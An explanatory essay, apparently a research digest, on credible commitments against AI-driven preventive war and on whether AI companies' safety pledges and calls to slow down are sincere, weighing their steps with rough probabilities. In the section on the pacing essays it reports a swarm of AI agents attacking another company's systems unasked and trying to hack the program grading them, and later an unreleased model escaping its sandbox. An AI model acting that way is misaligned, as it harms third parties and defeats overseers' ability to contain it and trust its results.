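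The United States could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. Because the chips could be used where they were, there would be no need to set a date for returning them, after which the promise would lose its force. But in the game the stake would have to be worth at least as much as dominance, and a dominant country might seize the chips, though it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

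**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. For them to reassure rivals, the rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction, and the United States could not also keep a large arsenal of unrestricted weapons. The sensors would have to resist deception by an operator faking an attack or an enemy hiding one. A simpler limit, such as making a missile disable itself in a rival's airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location.

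**Automatic degradation** would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, for instance by cutting power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A dominant country might escape the penalty if there were a way to halt it, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

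These last three mechanisms would require the United States to give up some sovereignty, which Patell and Guest consider very unlikely today. They present the mechanisms as options for a time when preventive war seems much closer. The model specification proposal may meet similar resistance. Delaney, writing before their paper, thought the United States might refuse to bind itself even that far, and found it hard to imagine anything done beforehand that would constrain it afterwards.

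### Is a decisive advantage possible?

Restraint would be unnecessary if nobody could gain a decisive advantage. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with 80,000 Hours, argues that a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave the attacker open to unacceptable losses. For example, 30 warheads would survive from an arsenal of 600. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

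AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less confident. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, letting the leading country build enough to make a disarming strike realistic before a weaker country could respond.

Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is achievable, but a rival that wrongly expects one may still attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks leaders will probably see for themselves that progress is gradual and uneven, and that this will calm them. Even a country that gained a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which ensures victory, from an overwhelming one, which ensures victory with almost no losses. With only a decisive advantage, the United States could still lose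 trade, resources or a few cities by attacking China.

### Does reassurance concede too much?

Some Americans will object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest answer that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if the United States won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war. Threats also depend on reassurance. RUSI's *Reassurance in the Age of AI* quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a threat to shoot deters only if the other side believes it won't be shot if it stops.

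NIPP (2026) makes the harsher argument that Beijing wants AI arms control treaties because it intends to cheat while American law holds the United States to its side. This objection is weaker against restraint than against a treaty, because the United States could adopt restraint without a Chinese promise. If American law binds the government as firmly as NIPP says, it also makes an American promise more believable. Patell and Guest acknowledge a different danger, that rivals might threaten war to extract commitments that go well beyond respect for their sovereignty.

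### How much reassurance is enough?

A rival may not believe the United States. It may also doubt that a government promise covers private companies, or see no difference between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as evidence of American state power.

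Their main reply is that an uncertain rival needs less reassurance. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. In the game, the rival waits if it thinks the chance of being trampled is no more than 20 percent. If it is sure that the United States will get the advantage, it must be at least 80 percent sure of American restraint to wait. But suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get it. The overall chance of an American advantage is then 30 percent, and the rival would wait even if it thought the United States was 66 percent likely to exploit that advantage.

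This reply is strongest when the rival has a lot to lose from war and could survive being trampled. If it would lose 500 instead of 50 by being trampled, it would wait only if the chance of that was at most 2 percent. With the same doubts about the advantage, it would then need to be about 93 percent sure of American restraint. A government that feared for its own survival might well put the loss at 500.

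Patell and Guest add that the lead may be temporary, so a promise may need to hold only until the rival catches up. A shorter period would reduce the risk of type shift because there would be fewer changes of government. But a leading country that expected to lose its advantage would have more reason to use it quickly.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* calls credible commitments not to misuse superintelligence the biggest single way to reduce the risk of war over AI, but also very difficult to make. Other proposals rely less on such commitments. Mazarr would begin with formal pledges between rivals not to attack each other's AI programs, but thinks there is too little trust for pledges to be enough and puts more weight on resilience, such as dispersed data centers and stronger cyber defenses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*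 (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter a rival's new weapons.

Unlike a promise, resilience can protect a country even if its rival is insincere. But it can also alarm the rival, because a government planning to exploit its lead would want its data centers safe from sabotage as much as a restrained one would. The rival might decide to strike before the work was finished. Resilience on the rival's side is more reassuring. If China could protect enough of its missiles to reduce the loss it would suffer if trampled from 50 to 12.5, it would wait even if it saw an 80 percent chance of being trampled.

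Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods for keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal cooperative intentions. Sharing these methods would be useful in any case, but it would be weak evidence of restraint, because even a leading country with aggressive aims would not want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

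A mutual limit on AI development could keep either side from gaining a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that such a deal holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If a country needed a year to respond and its rival could turn a secret advance into a decisive weapon in six months, the rival's promise would leave it exposed even if the rival were honest.

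## Do AI companies mean their safety pledges and their calls to slow down?

Outsiders can now compare some of the safety promises AI companies have made since 2023 with what the companies did. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the next year. Their promises included testing models before release, guarding unreleased model weights against theft and publishing what their systems can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, not all the same ones, promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

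### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric based on the eight White House commitments to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

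A score based on disclosure is an uncertain guide to conduct, because a company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to disclose how. If 40 percent of companies with proper protection disclosed nothing about it, and 70 percent of companies without it also disclosed nothing, then an observer who thought a company had a 50 percent chance of protecting its weights should lower that estimate to about 36 percent after seeing a score of zero.

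*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that companies didn't state a capability level at which they would pause. The scores cover only what companies promised, so a company could score well with an ambitious framework and then ignore it.

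Companies also report on themselves. Anthropic keeps a public page, last updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Amodei has conceded the weakness of such documents, writing of the company's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

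### Pledges that companies changed or dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the dangers, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relied on Axios, the company still promises to hold back dangerous models, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

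A company that sincerely hoped for restraint could give Kaplan's reason, since stopping alone hands the lead to somebody else, but so could a company that only wanted to win. The reason also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. The company may have expected rivals or governments to follow its example and changed its mind when too few did, or it may have made the promise when keeping it seemed to require little sacrifice. Either way, observers now know that Anthropic will withdraw a promise it has come to think unwise, and they should discount its other unilateral promises accordingly.

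One critic, who would like Anthropic to stop scaling up its models, read the change similarly. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* calls it the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government but does not take it as a sign that Anthropic's leaders are indifferent to safety. In the critic's view, they will do what they think is right, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust their judgment.

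Other companies have loosened or missed commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

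Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that documents like these had served their purpose but dealt mainly with releasing finished models. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI now also writes a "safety case" (a reasoned argument that a step is safe) before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Replacing an outdated promise can be sensible, but it means outsiders seldom see the same promise tested for long.

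### The two pacing essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that drew Beijing's criticism, Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

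Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it well.

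His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

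Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

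### How rival companies answered

Altman agreed with Amodei within a day or so and promised to admit independent evaluators too. He later said that pacing meant moving more slowly than was possible, and that companies could begin without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption. On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI released *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring proof of adequate safeguards each time models pass a capability threshold. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

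Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the "direction is correct", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He pointed to his July proposal for an American standards body (also described in Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*). Companies would submit new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The industry would pay for the body, the federal government would supervise it, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if necessary. Hassabis did not promise to let evaluators into DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026).

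Musk replied, "Dario is right", without saying what he was right about. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He argued that each company already has reason to make its models safe, because customers avoid agents that ignore instructions and the law holds companies liable for harm. As an example, he said Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and had not asked anyone else to do the same. He also said that Meta puts most of its computing power into products and that other companies could too, instead of racing toward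 recursive self-improvement.

| Company | Rule it favored for everyone | Step it reported taking alone | Basis for believing the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law covering all leading companies | Evaluators, six-week delay, 14-day wait | Evaluators, partly; a securities filing |
| OpenAI | Shared capability thresholds | Training pause, evaluators, published progress figures | Evaluators, partly; press reports |
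| Google DeepMind | An outside standards body | None in its reply | |
| xAI | None | None in its reply | |
| Meta | None; each company decides | Muse delay, computing power for products | Meta's own account |

By the same standard, OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of caution than it first looks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own statement gives a later date, which may refer to the same pause or a second one. Any company, whatever its objectives, would probably stop to repair a system that had just broken out. Meta's delay is also weaker evidence, since a company whose agents misbehave in customers' accounts has commercial reasons to wait.

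### Three readings of Amodei's conduct

Amodei and his colleagues may want everyone to slow down because they believe what they say. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, has spent years weighing corporate claims and thinks that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it" (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). That is one reporter's impression, but there is other evidence of real worry inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

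Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying he feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they could not control. Giving up a job is much harder than signing a petition, so his resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it counts against Anthropic's sincerity.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has written that the company withheld a model called Mythos from release between February and June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. A point in his favor is unexpected from a blog hostile to him, but the estimate of the loss is his own.

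**Blocking rivals.** David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Clark in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. A company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for mandatory tests and outside auditors more easily than a start-up can. Amodei's own words are the best evidence for this reading. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so whoever was ahead would stay ahead. In November he said that Anthropic's strategy of drawing others toward better practices works best if Anthropic is the leading company.

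Amodei openly wants to block China, as his support for export controls shows. Sacks accuses him of also wanting to block American competitors.

Some of the proposals don't fit that charge well. An established company using regulation to protect itself would normally want one federal rule that overrides the states and protects it from lawsuits if it complies. According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, Amodei asked that states remain free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law not protect companies from liability. Thresholds based on a model's capabilities would also apply first to Anthropic and its closest competitors, and would not affect most start-ups.

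**Publicity around the stock market listing.** Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus when the September essay appeared. The company filed a public version on October 26, listed its shares on November 19 and published Part 2 eleven days later. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Tech Trenches found that the prospectus had already listed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors, and complained that Anthropic presented the same delay as leadership on safety after the listing. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9.

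The jump in the share price is weak evidence of motive. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Even if the essay caused the rise, that would show how investors reacted, and Amodei might have expected them to dislike a delay. An essay meant to sell shares would also have helped more before November 19 than after the company had collected the money, though its founders still had reason to care about the price.

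The prospectus helps to show that the delay was real, since a false statement there could bring lawsuits. The reason it gives for the delay, protecting model weights from theft, fits every reading of Anthropic's motives, because a company that cared only about money would want that too.

### How much each step reveals

A company can have several motives at once, so it is useful to ask which one mattered most. The table gives rough judgments of how likely Anthropic would have been to take each step if a given motive had been its main one.

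| Step | Sincere concern | Blocking | Publicity | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call on all companies to slow down | 90% | 90% | 80% | Anyone |
| Admit evaluators who can publish | 60% | 30% | 40% | The evaluators |
| Delay pretraining by six weeks | 50% | 20% | 40% | Anthropic; evaluators who see its plans |
| Wait 14 days before using a model on its successor | 50% | 40% | 60% | Anthropic; evaluators who see its logs |
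| Ask for a law that also binds Anthropic | 70% | 80% | 40% | Anyone who reads the proposals |

The call to slow down is almost no evidence of a company's aims when the company is unlikely to come first, and in a crowded race nearly every company is unlikely to. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If three of them had equal chances, each would have a 33 percent chance of coming first, which is low enough that even a company whose aim is to win would prefer a halt by all three to racing on. Anthropic may have a better chance than that, but its support for a halt would be informative only if it were clearly ahead.

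A slowdown may keep the companies in their present order, which would suit the leader, whereas a halt would suit a company that had fallen behind. This is one reason not to take Zuckerberg's refusal as proof that Meta is reckless. A company might refuse because it needed to catch up, or because it sincerely trusted its own precautions.

An observer who began with equal confidence in the three readings and multiplied all five rows would put sincere concern at 66 percent, publicity at 22 percent and blocking at 12 percent. But the steps are not independent, because a company that had decided to look careful would have admitted evaluators, announced a delay and adopted a waiting period together. If the observer counts only the delay out of those three, sincere concern falls to 54 percent, blocking rises to 25 percent and publicity stays at 22 percent.

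The probability of blocking depends heavily on how one interprets the delay. The table assumes that a company trying to hold back its competitors would be reluctant to slow itself. If it wanted the extra weeks anyway to protect its model weights, the chance that it would delay might be 40 percent instead of 20. The probability of sincere concern would then drop to 43 percent, and that of blocking would rise to 39. Reasonable people can therefore look at the same five steps and disagree about what Amodei mostly wants.

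The size of the steps also matters, and critics think they are too small. Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to braking from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If six more generations of models separated today's systems from a critical level, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

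The actual delay would be shorter than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first small step, and he wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. A sincere company that feared losing its place would ask everyone to wait two or three months while waiting only two weeks itself, but so would an insincere company that wanted credit for the request.

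Anthropic's general speed is similarly ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. METR's researchers thought much of the speed came from AI itself, which is what Amodei had warned about. The estimate compares Anthropic's speed with the previous year's, so it cannot show whether the company changed course after September.

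A conditional offer could reveal a company's motives better than more essays. Anthropic, for example, could offer to adopt a 60-day wait as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, with the same evaluators checking all three. A company interested mainly in publicity would be reluctant to make that offer because the others might accept. To distinguish sincere concern from a wish to hold competitors back, the offer would need a rule that restricts the leader most, such as a longer wait for whichever company has the most capable model. A company that mainly wanted to hold others back would oppose that rule whenever it expected to lead. A refusal would be weaker evidence, though, because Amodei believes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

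### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see the run begin in January, though evaluators with employee-like access might see both. Anthropic gave six METR staff that access in October 2026, about a month after Amodei promised it. Its *An update on independent evaluators* likens them to resident bank examiners. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

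OpenAI announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies kept a promise they made in September, but thezvi argues neither has delivered the full access the phrase suggests, because they also have intellectual property to hide.

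With enough access, evaluators could check the dates of a training run against internal plans and computing records, and see whether a new model was used for capability research during its first 14 days. They could also look for risks that the published reports leave out. Deciding whether a project counts as safety work would be harder, since Anthropic draws that line itself and better tools for training a model can serve both safety and capability research.

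As with the weapons inspections in Iraq, a clean report is stronger evidence if the evaluators would probably have caught a breach. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company will break its 14-day rule. If the evaluators would catch a breach 60 percent of the time, a clean report should lower that estimate to about 15 percent. If they saw only selected documents and would catch a breach 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. Outsiders therefore need to know how much access the evaluators had as well as what they found.

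METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed is some evidence that evaluators can publish unwelcome facts. It appeared two weeks before the company sold shares to the public, when bad publicity would have been expensive, though some investors may have welcomed faster progress. METR still differs from bank examiners, who work for a public authority with legal powers. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires the company to keep it there. Amodei wants a law to require embedded evaluators, and Hassabis would put the examiners in a separate body.

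Evaluators could test one of the central claims about motive only indirectly. The six-week delay would look like a smaller sacrifice if they found that Anthropic had planned it for technical reasons before anyone raised safety, and a larger one if they found that managers had argued against it because of the lost revenue. Minutes of those discussions would still not show what the company would do if a competitor passed it.

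OpenAI's progress figures are harder to check. The company published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, over time and proposed using it with other evaluations to set thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's own code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity would therefore be less restrictive for a company whose strength lay in such reasoning, so observers who suspect Anthropic of shaping rules to suit itself should ask whether OpenAI is doing the same.

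### Musk's pause letter and his bid for OpenAI

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A Nevada filing shows that he had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, earlier that month. He introduced it publicly as xAI in July.

Critics thought Musk, a latecomer, was trying to slow the leader while he caught up. Musk said he had never expected anyone to pause and wanted to be on record as recommending it. When he launched xAI, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. Kaplan gave similar reasoning for Anthropic in 2026. Any company in a race would give this answer, whatever its real objectives. Musk also had no advanced model to stop training, so he gave up almost nothing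 by signing.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. His company, Anthropic, was then behind OpenAI and had less to lose from a pause. He began calling for a slowdown once Anthropic was at or near the front. This timing is evidence against the idea that he wanted time to catch up, but not against the idea that a leading company wants to preserve its lead.

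In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. OpenAI was then planning to restructure to give its commercial arm more independence from the nonprofit. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and was suing it over its change of direction, said he wanted to make it open and focused on safety again. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid and called it an attempt to disrupt his competition. Altman said that Musk was trying to slow the company down, and OpenAI later told a court that the bid was a sham.

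Musk's public offer of $97.4 billion could hinder OpenAI even if it failed. The nonprofit would have to receive a fair price for giving up control to the commercial arm, and the offer made a lower price harder to defend. Musk's lawyers also told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI's board kept the charity's mission and stopped its conversion to a for-profit. A buyer who mainly wanted to own OpenAI would have had little reason to make that concession. It fits both a founder who cared about the original mission and a competitor who wanted to stop OpenAI from converting.

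Musk could have helped observers tell these apart by accepting the same restriction himself. It applied only to OpenAI and left xAI, a commercial company, free to raise money as it liked.
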